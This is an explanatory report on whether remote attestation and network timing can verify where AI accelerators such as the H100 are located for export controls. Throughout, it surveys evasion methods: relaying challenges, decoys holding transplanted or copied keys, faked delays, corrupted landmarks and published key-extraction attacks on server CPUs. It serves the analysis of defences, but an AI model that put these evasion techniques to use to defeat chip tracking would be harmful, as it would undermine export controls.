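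Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced together how the H100 uses this key. They combined Nvidia's patents and open-source driver code with experiments on the hardware. The GPU does not sign its reports directly with the fused identity key. When it starts, it mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive another key, the attestation key. It uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key, which then signs the reports. A verifier can follow the certificates back to Nvidia:

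```
Nvidia root certificate
  -> model certificate
  -> provisioner certificate
  -> device identity certificate   (unique to one GPU)
  -> attestation certificate       (key derived using the firmware)
  -> signed attestation report
```

A chip registry could use the device identity certificate to recognise each GPU. The verifier should start from its own copy of the root certificate, since the host software could supply a false one. It should also use Nvidia's online service to check whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.

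The GPU derives a different attestation key for each firmware version, so an attacker who copied only one of these keys could imitate the GPU running only that version. The copy would stop working if the verifier later required a new version. An attacker who obtained the fused secret and the identity key could keep imitating the GPU after firmware updates. The location of the fused secret and identity key doesn't establish whether anyone can extract either from an H100.

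Sources disagree about which part of the H100 signs the report. A talk at Nvidia's 2023 developer conference assigned attestation to the Foundation Security Processor, the first of the chip's security controllers to start. Nvidia's patents assign it to SEC2, a processor for confidential computing. The engineer in the forum thread said the signing software runs on the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip. The disagreement makes the design harder to audit, but all three processors are on the H100 chip, so it does not change where the key sits.

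Nvidia designed the keys to reassure cloud customers, who mainly worry that someone with access to the server could read or alter their data. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the design covers "basic physical attacks", such as devices that intercept data between the CPU and GPU, but not "sophisticated physical attacks". *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the IBM and Ohio State study, says the security model excludes attacks that involve opening the GPU package and probing the wiring inside, on the grounds that this is highly impractical in real-world settings.

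That assumption is reasonable for a rogue technician in a cloud data centre, but much less safe for export controls or a treaty, where the attacker may own many GPUs and have a laboratory. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) concludes that hardware of this kind will need robust protection against physical attacks, possibly by states.

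The cloud model also treats removing a GPU as a denial-of-service attack, which means interrupting a customer's work, and includes no protection against it. For chip tracking, removing the GPU and taking it to another country is the main violation. An H100 that attests correctly after such a move still meets Nvidia's stated security goals.

Less information is public about other generations. Nvidia introduced the on-die root of trust and attested start-up with Hopper, so trackers can't assume that older chips such as the A100 have an equivalent. Nvidia says in *Confidential AI Solutions* that its confidential computing also covers Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but that does not establish how Rubin stores its keys. The driver code that Gu and colleagues examined suggests that Nvidia moved some start-up security functions to SEC2 in Blackwell, so the H100's details may not apply exactly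 to Blackwell chips.

Much of the firmware is also closed, and Nvidia does not publish specifications for its control registers, the settings through which software operates the GPU. When Gu and colleagues scanned an H100 in confidential mode, 1,042 register fields, only 0.02% of those scanned, still returned non-zero values. Outsiders cannot tell what most of these 1,042 fields do. Independent researchers therefore have to take some of the protection on trust, although the scan is not evidence that the identity key leaks.

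AMD appears in Nvidia's documentation as a maker of host CPUs. Its Secure Encrypted Virtualization feature protects virtual machines, and a signature from that feature identifies an AMD CPU. The signature doesn't show where an AMD accelerator keeps its identity key, and Nvidia's design doesn't show this either. Before relying on the identity of AMD's accelerators, a verifier would need AMD to establish whether each one has a unique key, which die holds it and which physical attacks its protection covers.

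### Why the host CPU carries the messages

Even when the key is inside the compute die, a challenge usually has to pass through the host CPU, which runs the server's operating system and network software. In the H100, the processor that manages the GPU exchanges messages only with Nvidia's driver, which also runs on the CPU. A challenge therefore goes from the network to the host software and then to the GPU, and the signature returns the same way.

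The host cannot forge the GPU's signature, but it can delay, drop or forward messages. In experiments on the H100's confidential mode, Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia encrypts the contents of commands between the driver and the GPU but leaves much of the accompanying information readable. A malicious host could use that information to repeat, reorder or omit commands. An unpredictable challenge prevents the host from passing off an old answer as new, but the host can still delay the new answer.

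Location checks have to allow for the time spent inside the server:

```
measured round trip = network travel + host handling + signing

maximum distance in km
    = 100 x (measured round trip - time allowed for handling and signing)

(all times in milliseconds)
```

The factor of 100 is half the speed of light in fibre, in kilometres per millisecond, because the signal has to travel both ways. If an answer takes 9 milliseconds and the verifier allows no time for the server, the GPU must be within 900 kilometres. If the verifier allows 3 milliseconds for handling and signing, it will calculate a limit of 600 kilometres. But an owner who cuts this time to 1 millisecond could pass with the GPU up to 800 kilometres away. Allowing no time is safer but gives a less precise location.

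Variation in the server's response time makes this harder. When Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 memory transfers between a CPU and an H100, the times fell into two clusters, and large transfers took noticeably longer than small ones. This shows that the delay through the host varies, although the transfers were not location checks. The unsigned proposal would take several measurements, typically 20, and use the fastest. This removes much of the random delay but cannot remove a delay that affects every answer.

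The verifier also has to time the accelerator's own response. In the unsigned proposal, the chip proves its identity when it opens an encrypted connection to a landmark, and the landmark then sends its timing pings. The CPU manages that connection. If the CPU could answer the pings itself, a host in Tokyo could pass the timing test while a GPU in Shanghai supplied only the first, untimed signature. The proposal therefore says the CPU should only pass on messages that the accelerator has signed. This protects the timing only if the accelerator signs a fresh challenge in each timed exchange.

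Some newer designs put the CPU and GPU in one unit, which limits how far apart they can be. The owner can still put a relay between the whole unit and the internet.

Sending the challenge through the BMC would avoid the host CPU, but existing BMC software may be poorly suited to precise timing. Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* describes the process for the switch tray, the unit that connects GPUs in its GB200 systems. The verifier sends the BMC a challenge, the BMC starts a background task to collect the signed measurements, and the verifier repeatedly checks whether the task has finished. This is adequate for checking firmware, but the wait would make the location estimate much less precise. A BMC used for tracking would need a faster way to deliver signatures.

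### One server key or eight chip keys

Suppose an owner declares that a server with eight H100s is in Tokyo but wants to use the GPUs in Shanghai. One tracking scheme registers the server under a single key in its TPM. Another registers eight keys, one in each GPU die.

GPUs in servers like this can be easy to remove. In Lenovo's service instructions for one H100 server, each GPU is a separate module on a unit that slides out of the chassis. With the TPM scheme, the owner can remove all eight GPUs, or only three, and leave the rest of the server running in Tokyo. The TPM still signs challenges correctly, so the original server becomes the decoy. The TPM could also sign a list of installed GPUs, but that list would have to come from software on the owner's server.

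With die-level keys, the verifier checks for eight signatures, so removing three GPUs leaves three signatures missing. The owner can't leave those GPUs' keys behind without leaving the GPUs too, so he has to clone three keys or relay three sets of challenges.

| | One TPM key | Eight die-level keys |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures the verifier expects | One | Eight |
| Effect of removing three GPUs | None | Three missing answers |
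| Transplanting to hide all eight | Leave the TPM in Tokyo | Impractical |
| Cloning to hide all eight | Extract one key | Extract eight keys |
| Relaying to hide all eight | One forwarding box | One forwarding box |
| Keys for 1,000 GPUs | 125 | 1,000 |

Die-level keys make cloning a whole server much riskier for the owner. If, for illustration, each extraction had a 90% chance of working and otherwise destroyed the part, the owner would have a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of copying all eight die-level keys without losing a GPU. He would have a 90% chance of copying the TPM key, and failure would not destroy any GPUs. Die-level keys would hardly make relaying more difficult, because one network box can forward challenges for all eight GPUs.

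Eight keys have no advantage over one if something inside the server combines their signatures into one result. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, describes a system in which a server, a BMC or an outside service checks each component's certificate and signature. If the owner's BMC did the checking and sent the verifier only a signed "all eight passed" message, the verifier would again be relying on one server-level key. To avoid this, the verifier needs the eight original signatures, each made in response to its own challenge.

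Existing tools can check several components together. Nvidia says its eight-GPU confidential mode for Hopper attests both the GPUs and the switches that connect them. Intel offers a service that checks a confidential virtual machine and its H100 or B200 GPUs in one process (Intel, 2026). A tracking scheme could build on these tools, but the tools would need to preserve each GPU's identity and support timed challenges.

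The key's location also affects repairs. If a TPM fails, the registry has to accept a new key for a server whose eight GPUs may not have changed. An owner could exploit this by falsely claiming that the old TPM had failed, keeping it in a decoy and registering the replacement. The registry would at least need to cancel the old key, and perhaps send an inspector. If a GPU with a die-level key fails, only one entry changes, and the registry can require evidence of what happened to that GPU.

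The imbalance grows with the size of the system. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 connects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. If the rack had only one key, an owner could hide the movement of all 72 GPUs by leaving behind the small part that holds it. Putting a key in each GPU would require a separate answer for each one.

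## Can response times reveal a relayed challenge?

Response times can reveal a relay when the detour takes long compared with ordinary network delays. This is usually the case between Shanghai and Tokyo, but often not between Kaliningrad and Gdansk. Security researchers encountered the same problem with ordinary PCs long before anyone proposed tracking AI chips.

### A genuine answer from the wrong machine

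*Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) describes a relay attack on a user who wants to know whether her computer is running trustworthy software before she types a password into it. The computer has a TPM that can sign a report on its software, and she has a small trusted device, such as a USB fob, that sends the challenge and checks the signature. Malware on the computer intercepts the challenge and forwards it to a second computer, which belongs to the attacker and runs exactly the software she expects. The second computer's TPM signs an accurate report about that computer. The fob accepts the report, and the user types her password into the infected computer.

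This is the cuckoo attack, which works because the TPM manufacturer's certificate confirms that a key belongs to a genuine TPM but doesn't identify the computer containing that TPM. Parno expressed the situation as six logical rules and derived a contradiction from them, that the same computer is both trusted and untrusted. He traced the fault to the rule that accepts a computer's own report of which TPM it contains.

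A chip registry partly fixes this, because the verifier already has the public key of the chip it is checking and will reject another chip's signature. *Trust Extension For Commodity Computers*, a later article covering the same attack, recommends a similar short-term measure for PCs, which is to print a digest of the TPM's public key on the case.

Knowing which TPM should answer still doesn't show where it is. *Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink, Sherman and colleagues, 2011) revises the attack to show this. In its version, the user knows the public key of a public kiosk, such as a cash machine. The adversary steals the kiosk, puts an imposter in its place and forwards every challenge to the stolen machine over a fast link. The expected TPM answers, but from another location, just as a GPU in Shanghai does when a box in Tokyo forwards challenges to it.

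Parno also considered disconnecting the computer from the network during the check, so that the malware couldn't forward the challenge. He rejected the idea because the attacker owns the second TPM and could clone it instead, by extracting its key beforehand and giving the malware a copy. Disconnecting also wouldn't work for chip tracking, because a distant landmark needs the network to reach the chip.

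### From delay to distance

What a landmark can do is measure how long the answer took. If *T* is the one-way travel time in milliseconds, the responder can be no farther away than this:

```
signal in optical fibre:           distance in km = 200 x T
signal at the speed of light
in a vacuum:                       distance in km = 300 x T
```

The landmark measures the round-trip time and halves it to get *T*. The fibre figure is lower because light travels through glass at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The fibre figure gives a valid limit only if the attacker uses fibre for the whole route. Radio and laser signals travel through air or space at nearly the vacuum speed, so only the factor of 300 gives a limit that no attacker can beat.

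In the IAPS example, the honest Tokyo server's time of 4.665 milliseconds means it can be at most 933 kilometres away if the signal travels at the speed of light in fibre, or 1,400 kilometres at the speed of light in a vacuum. For the resold server in Shanghai, at 24.24 milliseconds, the limits are 4,848 and 7,272 kilometres.

The 24.24 milliseconds is an average for ordinary internet traffic, and an attacker who prepares carefully can do better. Osaka and Shanghai are about 1,360 kilometres apart along the earth's surface. A perfectly straight fibre would carry the signal in 6.8 milliseconds one way, and a perfectly straight vacuum path in about 4.5. The verifier has to choose a time limit with those figures in mind:

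| One-way limit | Average honest answer from Tokyo (4.665 ms) | Ideal vacuum relay from Shanghai (4.5 ms) | Ideal fibre relay from Shanghai (6.8 ms) | Ordinary internet route from Shanghai (24.24 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 5 ms | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| 8 ms | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| 25 ms | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

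A 5-millisecond limit on response time works well against relays over fibre. No limit can be long enough for the average response from Tokyo and short enough to rule out an ideal vacuum relay, because the vacuum relay is slightly faster. The conclusion that the Tokyo chip cannot be in China therefore depends on assuming that signals travel at fibre speed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, the circle of possible locations around Osaka just reaches Shanghai.

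That ideal relay probably can't be built on this route, because a signal can't follow the curve of the earth across the sea without something to pass it on. If a satellite 550 kilometres above the midpoint passed it on, the path would be about 1,800 kilometres long and take 6 milliseconds, which exceeds the 5-millisecond limit. IAPS adds that converting the signal between fibre and a radio or laser link also takes time, perhaps enough to make the method useless. Still, the margin is small, even though the two cities look far apart on a map.

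Using the vacuum factor everywhere would be safer, but IAPS's trial of it on real ping times suggested that legitimate chips would probably fail the check often, perhaps in more than half of cases. Moving the landmark is a better remedy. With a landmark in Tokyo, an honest answer could take well under a millisecond, while a signal from Shanghai, about 1,760 kilometres away, would need 5.9 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

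All these figures assume the attacker can make his traffic emerge right beside the landmark. If the verifier can force the answer to pass through the declared address in Tokyo, the route from Shanghai to Osaka grows to about 2,160 kilometres, or 10.8 milliseconds in fibre.

### Why Kaliningrad is harder than Shanghai

A relay over the 100 kilometres between Kaliningrad and Gdansk adds at least half a millisecond each way in fibre, or a third of a millisecond at the speed of light in a vacuum.

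Ordinary network delays can easily hide a delay that small, as the Tokyo example shows. Tokyo and Osaka are about 400 kilometres apart, so a straight, idle fibre would carry a signal between them in 2 milliseconds. The measured average is 4.665 milliseconds. Indirect routes and network equipment account for the other 2.7 milliseconds, more than five times what a relay from Kaliningrad would add. If a verifier sets its limit loosely enough to allow for ordinary delays of that size, a relayed response could also arrive within the limit.

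Internet routes can also be much more irregular than this. IAPS traced a packet from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 kilometres to cover a direct distance of 7,500. It also found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times farther from Seoul.

A landmark very close to the server can limit its possible location much more tightly. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, timed connections to a rented server with an Nvidia B200 GPU from 169 volunteer-run probes around the world. The nearest probe recorded a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, so the server had to be within 79 kilometres of it. A landmark in Gdansk that regularly got such quick answers could exclude Kaliningrad, though not by much.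 For an older rented V100 GPU in a region with fewer probes, the tightest limit was 298 kilometres, which would be too loose to exclude Kaliningrad.

In a much weaker test in the same paper, the researchers pinged 48 fixed points from the rented machine. Only 30 produced measurements, and the tightest distance limit was 3,168 kilometres. The test excluded nine of eleven false locations, including Tokyo and New York, but it could not exclude Reykjavik for a machine whose claimed site was in Sofia.

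These measurements locate a network connection, not a GPU. The host computer's network software answers the probes, so a computer in Gdansk could answer them while the GPU worked elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay argue that a fingerprint of the GPU solves this problem, because a stand-in cannot reproduce it. But a fingerprint takes about 2.5 seconds to measure, too long for a sub-millisecond exchange, so the computer in Gdansk could answer the probes itself and fetch the fingerprint from the distant GPU afterwards.

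For sites near a border, the unsigned proposal suggests using more landmarks or a second source of evidence, such as the authenticated signals of Europe's Galileo navigation satellites. Owners would have to install antennas to receive those signals.

### What loosens the limit

A quick answer shows that the responder is near. If the answer is slow, the responder may be far away or may have waited before replying. An owner can easily delay an answer, but this doesn't help against a strict time limit, because IAPS would treat any chip that misses the limit as possibly being in a restricted country.

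Adding delay helps an attacker more against systems that estimate a position from several landmarks. IAPS cites a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which attackers shifted the estimated location by up to 1,000 kilometres just by delaying replies, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A verifier that only needs to confirm that a chip is not in China can avoid this weakness because it doesn't need to estimate a position.

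**Private fibre** lets an attacker avoid congestion and indirect routes, for a monthly rent that varies with distance. The fibre limit still applies, since light travels no faster in a private cable than in a public one. Private fibre becomes a danger when the verifier assumes that signals travel more slowly than they could. The unsigned proposal would have landmarks ping one another to learn how delay relates to distance in each region, then fit a curve that covers about 95% of the readings.

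In an extreme case, a verifier might learn how distance relates to response time only from ordinary traffic between Shanghai and Osaka, which takes 24.24 milliseconds to cover 1,360 kilometres, or 56 kilometres per millisecond. An answer from Shanghai over ideal private fibre would arrive in 6.8 milliseconds, so the verifier would place the chip about 380 kilometres from Osaka, nearly the distance to Tokyo. IAPS found in 2024 that published methods generally assumed attackers had no private fibre, and that nobody had calculated how far such fibre could shift their estimates. Internet providers' records and traces of the packets' route might reveal an unusual path, but these take more effort to check than a response time.

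With **too few landmarks**, the verifier must measure from far away, so the circles showing where the chip could be are large. IAPS counts a declared site as covered if the nearest restricted territory is farther away than the measured time allows the chip to be. By this rule, a few landmarks are enough for all of South America or Australia, while parts of East Asia and Eastern Europe may need one for each major city. IAPS estimates that several dozen would cover the world for anti-smuggling purposes, though that may be optimistic for border cities. The unsigned proposal cites research that used 80 landmarks in Europe and was accurate to within about 100 kilometres, which is about the distance between Gdansk and Kaliningrad.

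**Compromised landmarks** make the distance calculation wrong by reporting false times. To hide a chip in Shanghai, the attacker needs a landmark near the declared site to report a shorter delay than it measured. A shift of 700 kilometres, as in the research that IAPS cites, would hide a move across many borders. Landmarks near a restricted country give the tightest limits but are also the easiest for that country's agents to reach.

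The usual defence against corrupted landmarks is to require agreement among landmarks. In the B200 test, one of the 169 probes reported a response time too short to be physically possible from its registered position, probably because its operator had registered the wrong position. The analysis discarded that probe because it conflicted with the other 168, and it would discard a single corrupted landmark for the same reason. But if an attacker controlled most of the landmarks near Tokyo, the analysis might discard the uncorrupted ones instead.

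Slow signing is a problem even on a perfect network, because each millisecond of uncertainty in the signing time adds 100 kilometres of uncertainty in the distance. *Trust Extension For Commodity Computers* reports that a TPM takes between 362 and 756 milliseconds to produce a signed report, depending on the model. The difference of 394 milliseconds corresponds to 39,400 kilometres, about once around the earth. Parno dismissed timing for the TPMs of 2008 because light could circle the earth about four times while an average TPM computed one signature, and because the signing time varied considerably even on a single TPM.

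### Timing a slow TPM

Fink and colleagues found that a slow TPM can still be useful if its delay is predictable. In their protocol, the user inserts a smart card into the kiosk. The card asks the TPM for a series of signed reports and compares the total time with earlier measurements of the same machine in safe conditions. Extra time suggests that the card's requests are travelling over a data link to a stolen kiosk.

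Fink and colleagues tested the idea on a Dell desktop with an STMicroelectronics TPM. Each run consisted of 200 requests and took about 149 seconds, or about 0.75 seconds per request. Total times varied very little within the largest cluster of runs. After including the smart card's variation, they calculated a standard deviation of 0.5 milliseconds for the whole run. At a 95% confidence level, a run that took 0.82 milliseconds longer than expected would count as suspicious.

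The exchange involved about 1.5 megabytes of data, so they calculated that the attacker would need a link of at least 14.8 gigabits per second to relay it in time. Wireless links at the time were not that fast, so the attacker would need a cable, which anyone inspecting the kiosk could see.

Their calculation includes the time needed to transmit the data but not the signal's travel time. Including travel time would make the test look even stricter. If a relay adds the same delay to each of 200 exchanges and the total added delay must stay under 0.82 milliseconds, the relay can add about 4 microseconds per exchange, enough for a detour of roughly 400 metres.

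The result is promising but much less solid than it appears. Fink and colleagues timed the TPM and the smart card separately and never ran the whole protocol or a real relay. They also based the 0.82-millisecond threshold on only one cluster of results. Some TPM runs took 4 milliseconds longer than others, probably because of the operating system's scheduling. The smart card times fell mainly into two groups 0.6 seconds apart, a gap more than 700 times the threshold. The researchers acknowledged that false alarms were likely.

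A chip tracker's timings would include noise from the internet, which a card plugged into a kiosk avoids. As with the card, though, a verifier can subtract a long signing time if it has measured that particular device and the time hardly varies. It would need to check this for each GPU model, and perhaps again after firmware updates.

### Taking the signature out of the timed exchange

Cryptographers have a neater solution, which is to stop timing the signature. Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced it in 1993 in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*. Applied to a tracked chip, their method has three stages:

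1. **Commit.** The key holder picks a string of secret random bits, called a mask here, and sends the verifier a commitment to it. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the verifier cannot read the mask yet, and the key holder cannot change it later.

2. **Exchange bits quickly.** The verifier sends one random bit and starts a clock. The key holder combines it with the next bit of the mask, replying 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ, and the verifier stops the clock. They repeat this many times.

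3. **Sign slowly.** The key holder reveals the mask and signs a record of all the challenges and replies. The verifier checks the signature, the commitment and each reply, then calculates the distance from the times in the second stage.

Comparing two bits takes almost no time, so nearly all the measured delay is the signal's travel time. The signature can take half a second without affecting the distance estimate, because it isn't timed.

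A relay fails because the box in Tokyo does not have the mask. It can forward the verifier's bit to Shanghai and wait, in which case the reply is late. It can guess the reply and be right half the time. Or it can guess the verifier's next bit and send that to Shanghai early, but a wrong guess leaves a challenge in the chip's signed record that the verifier never sent. Whichever kind of guess it makes, its chance of success halves with each round:

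```
chance of passing n rounds by guessing = (1/2)^n

n = 20:  about 1 in 1 million
n = 32:  about 1 in 4.3 billion
```

A distant key holder cannot cheat by replying early, because it would have to reply before receiving the challenge bit.

Later designs adapted the method to weaker devices. In 2005, Gerhard Hancke and Markus Kuhn published one for radio tags that cannot easily compute signatures. The tag and the reader use a shared secret to prepare two strings of bits, and each challenge bit determines which string the next reply comes from. The protocol needs no final signature. But a relay that queries the tag in advance can pass each round with a chance of three quarters, so the reader needs about 48 rounds to match the security of 20 in the Brands–Chaum design. The shared secret would also be inconvenient for chip tracking, because each verifier would need a secret in common with each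 chip, whereas anyone can check a signature with the public key.

Sending challenge bits one at a time makes little sense over the internet because every message travels in a packet. One packet can carry 128 challenge bits, which makes guessing hopeless even in a single round. Rounds are repeated instead to find the rare one in which the network was almost idle.

Distance bounding could help considerably with an AI chip. Suppose, for illustration, that a GPU takes 300 milliseconds to sign and that this time varies by 10 milliseconds. The variation would add 1,000 kilometres to the distance limit, whereas a one-microsecond comparison would add 100 metres. However, the reply must come from inside the key holder, or the host computer could produce it. Distance bounding also removes only the signing time, not the delay in the host CPU.

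### When the chip helps the attacker

The guessing argument assumes that the chip follows the protocol and keeps the mask secret until the quick exchange is over, and that the attacker controls only the messages. Cryptographers call this kind of attack mafia fraud, and the Brands–Chaum protocol stops it.

Altered firmware could defeat the timing check. A GPU in Shanghai running the owner's firmware could send the mask to the box in Tokyo before the exchange starts. The box would then answer each challenge immediately and correctly. Afterwards it would send the record to Shanghai, where the GPU would sign it with the genuine key. The verifier would see prompt replies and a valid signature, although the identity key never left Shanghai. This is called terrorist fraud, in which a distant device helps a nearby accomplice pass without handing over its long-term key.

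Some protocols discourage such help by building the replies so that anyone who has the full set of masks can also work out the long-term key. This may deter an employee from lending a door pass to a friend for an afternoon, because the friend could keep getting in afterwards. It does little to deter a chip owner whose accomplice is his own box in Tokyo. He would be glad for the box to have the key, since that would turn the relay into a clone.

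A tracker therefore has to rely on the firmware. Because the H100's attestation key depends on its firmware, a verifier could refuse any version it has not approved. That would catch an owner who installs modified firmware, but it might miss one who exploits a flaw in an approved version after the GPU has started, because the measurements would still be correct. It would be safer for a hardware circuit to generate the mask and send the replies without letting any software read the mask.

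### Checking for the same machine instead of the distance

Another group of defences doesn't use timing. They check whether two pieces of evidence come from the same machine, or whether a machine belongs to a particular organisation. Their designers mainly wanted to protect cloud customers' data, and all three recent examples below deal with server CPUs, not GPUs.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes an operator who claims to run a customer's confidential virtual machine in a reputable data centre but runs it on a server in his own building, where he can attack the hardware. The CPU will attest to the software in either place. If the verifier also asks for a report from a TPM that the cloud company has certified, the operator can rent an honest cloud server and relay the answers from its TPM.

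The defence ties the two reports together. When the server starts, its TPM records measurements of the host software. The key that signs the TPM reports works only while those measurements match an approved state. The virtual machine puts a digest of the matching public key into the report that the CPU signs. If someone substitutes a TPM report from another server, the digest won't match that report's key. The cloud company's certificate then identifies the physical TPM. The software measurements alone can't identify it, because two servers with the same software produce the same values.

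Rezabek and colleagues proved that this combination resists relaying by an attacker who controls all the software on the host. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware and that the cloud company protects its buildings and certifies only its own machines. They estimated that each check takes about 0.6 seconds in total. A hardware TPM report took about 0.55 seconds and a software-based one 0.3, while on one local server the CPU's report alone took around 1.1 seconds.

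*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) does without the TPM. Server CPUs with trusted execution environments have a unique chip number that appears in their attestation evidence or the manufacturer's certificates. An organisation signs a certificate containing the number of each CPU it manages. The verifier checks the attestation as usual, then checks that its chip number matches the one in the organisation's certificate, so an attacker cannot present an attestation from his own CPU with someone else's certificate. In tests on two Intel systems, the comparison added only about 5 milliseconds.

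This is close to what a chip registry does, and it has the same limit. The certificate shows that the organisation has vouched for this CPU, but not that the CPU is still in the organisation's building. Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot reach the organisation's machines, and that the organisation revokes a machine's certificate when it sells the machine.

*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a secret supplied by the CPU to stop a corrupted program from using a clean software report from another computer. Two protected areas, one used by the program and one by the reporting service, each get a key from the CPU. The keys match if the areas are on the same machine and have the same code signer, and differ if they are on different machines. The reporting service's area encrypts the verifier's challenge with its key, and the program's area checks the result with its own key.

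Sasaki and colleagues modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on security protocols, and verified that relayed evidence cannot pass. They assumed that the operating system's kernel is trustworthy and that no attacker physically moves the TPM to another machine, which is transplanting. The prototype took a median of 1,301 milliseconds to set up a connection, compared with 2.758 milliseconds for an ordinary encrypted one.

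These checks show whether the right machine responded, which was Parno's original question. They don't resolve the question Fink and colleagues raised, because an owner who ships a complete server to Shanghai keeps its CPU, TPM and memory together, so every comparison inside the server still succeeds. The checks would be useful to a verifier that trusts a large cloud company but not its customers or resellers. If the company vouches for the machines in its Tokyo data centre, a customer running a different server elsewhere could not pass by forwarding challenges to one of them.

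A designer could also combine the two approaches. A landmark would time a protected program on the CPU, and a same-machine check would tie the GPU to that CPU. None of the three systems provides such a check. It would have to withstand an owner who can open the machine and tamper with its hardware, an attacker all three systems exclude from their threat models.

### Why a nearby key defeats timing

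Better timing cannot detect transplanting or cloning, because the key that answers really is in Tokyo. A landmark that located the responder to within a metre, using a flawless distance-bounding protocol and honest firmware, would still find only the decoy.

The decoy might even answer sooner than the GPU did, since its messages don't have to pass through a graphics driver. Brass and Aarne suggest watching for sudden changes in response time. This could catch an owner when he switches to the decoy, unless he has recorded the GPU's response times beforehand and programmed the decoy to delay each reply to match.

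## Can an identity key be copied, and would anyone notice?

In 2025 researchers copied attestation keys out of current server CPUs with equipment costing less than $1,000. Nobody appears to have published the same result for the identity key inside an AI accelerator, which should be much harder to reach. But if an owner copied the key from their own chip and kept the original chip away from the verifier, nothing in the registry would reveal the copy.

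A decoy with a copied key answers correctly and at local speed, with no connection to the GPU. Since the key is only a few dozen bytes long, the owner can keep backups and put many keys in one machine. Hiding 1,000 GPUs by transplanting would require keeping 1,000 key holders powered and connected in Tokyo, whereas one cheap server with copied keys could answer for all of them. The server would keep reporting a GPU as present even after the real one had broken down in Shanghai.

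Scher and Thiergart call protecting the chip's private key the main security issue for remote location checks. Other advocates of tracking treat the problem as solved. ASF, an advocacy group, and GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, describe the key as "unextractable" in *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. Avellar and Grunewald list several ways to evade a timing check, including altered delays and captured landmarks, but not copied keys.

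### Keys copied from server CPUs

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recovered a key that Intel's server CPUs use to authenticate their attestations. They did this by observing encrypted data moving between the CPU and memory. The attack required physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for observing this data at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

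The stolen key let them certify signing keys of their own, so they could forge attestations without going back to the server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the attack time at about 15 minutes. One forged report contained nonsensical software measurements and still passed Intel's standard check at the highest trust level. A related attack on older Intel servers, WireTap, took under 45 minutes.

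The results for AMD were narrower. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys belonging to a program inside a protected virtual machine, but not the keys an AMD CPU uses to attest to its own identity.

Both manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop this kind of attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice covering its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, kept such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigations because it also considered these attacks out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research, and that software countermeasures would probably be expensive.

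Manufacturers sometimes release updates for attacks they consider out of scope. AMD did so in December 2025 for a different attack that also needs physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places that attack outside the security model. The memory problem is harder to fix because it comes from the encryption circuit itself. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change that circuit in existing CPUs through microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor.

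Chuang and colleagues also got past a check on an Nvidia GPU without extracting the GPU's key. They took a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer and, with their forged CPU attestation, presented it as their own. This is closer to relaying than to cloning. They copied only CPU keys, and a tracker that uses a key inside the accelerator die would not depend on those.

### Any genuine device, or one particular chip

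The damage from a stolen key depends on what the verifier checks. Some verifiers check only that a device is genuine. In 2025, for example, several blockchain networks admitted any server that could present a valid Intel attestation. WireTap describes using a forged attestation to join one network's test system and obtain the secret seed that its servers share. An attacker could use a single stolen key to present many nonexistent servers to such a network.

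A verifier that checks for a particular chip is harder to fool. Sakurai points out that a thief who can forge reports still cannot make them identify a different CPU, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the stolen key to the original CPU's unique number. The forged reports can still contain any lie about the software.

A chip registry puts a tracker in this stronger position. If GPU 17 and GPU 18 are both missing from Tokyo, a key copied from GPU 17 can be used to answer checks only for GPU 17.

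| | Verifier accepts any genuine device | Verifier expects a particular registered chip |
|---|---|---|
| What one copied key can answer for | Any number of chips | The chip it came from |
| Keys needed to hide 1,000 chips | 1 | 1,000 |
| Effect of cancelling one copied key | Every decoy using it fails | One decoy fails |

The tracker loses this advantage if an intermediate service reports only that the chip is a genuine H100, or if a BMC merges eight GPUs' signatures into one result.

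The blockchain networks moved towards the stricter kind of check. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response either already controlled who could join or began to do so. Chuang and colleagues suggest going further by having users trust only listed CPUs that are known to be in secure buildings. Chip trackers could also use a list, which would limit how useful each stolen key is, but they can't rely on the building to prevent theft because it belongs to the person under suspicion.

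### Has anyone copied an accelerator's key?

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly reported extracting an AI accelerator's identity key. This is only weak evidence that the keys are safe, because a government laboratory that managed it would have no reason to publish, and smugglers have little reason to try until trackers rely on these keys.

There is better reason to think that the 2025 method would not carry over. Nvidia states that its Blackwell GPUs never expose their fused signing key to software, firmware or the host computer. If the key stays inside the die, it does not cross the server's memory wiring, which Chuang and colleagues monitored.

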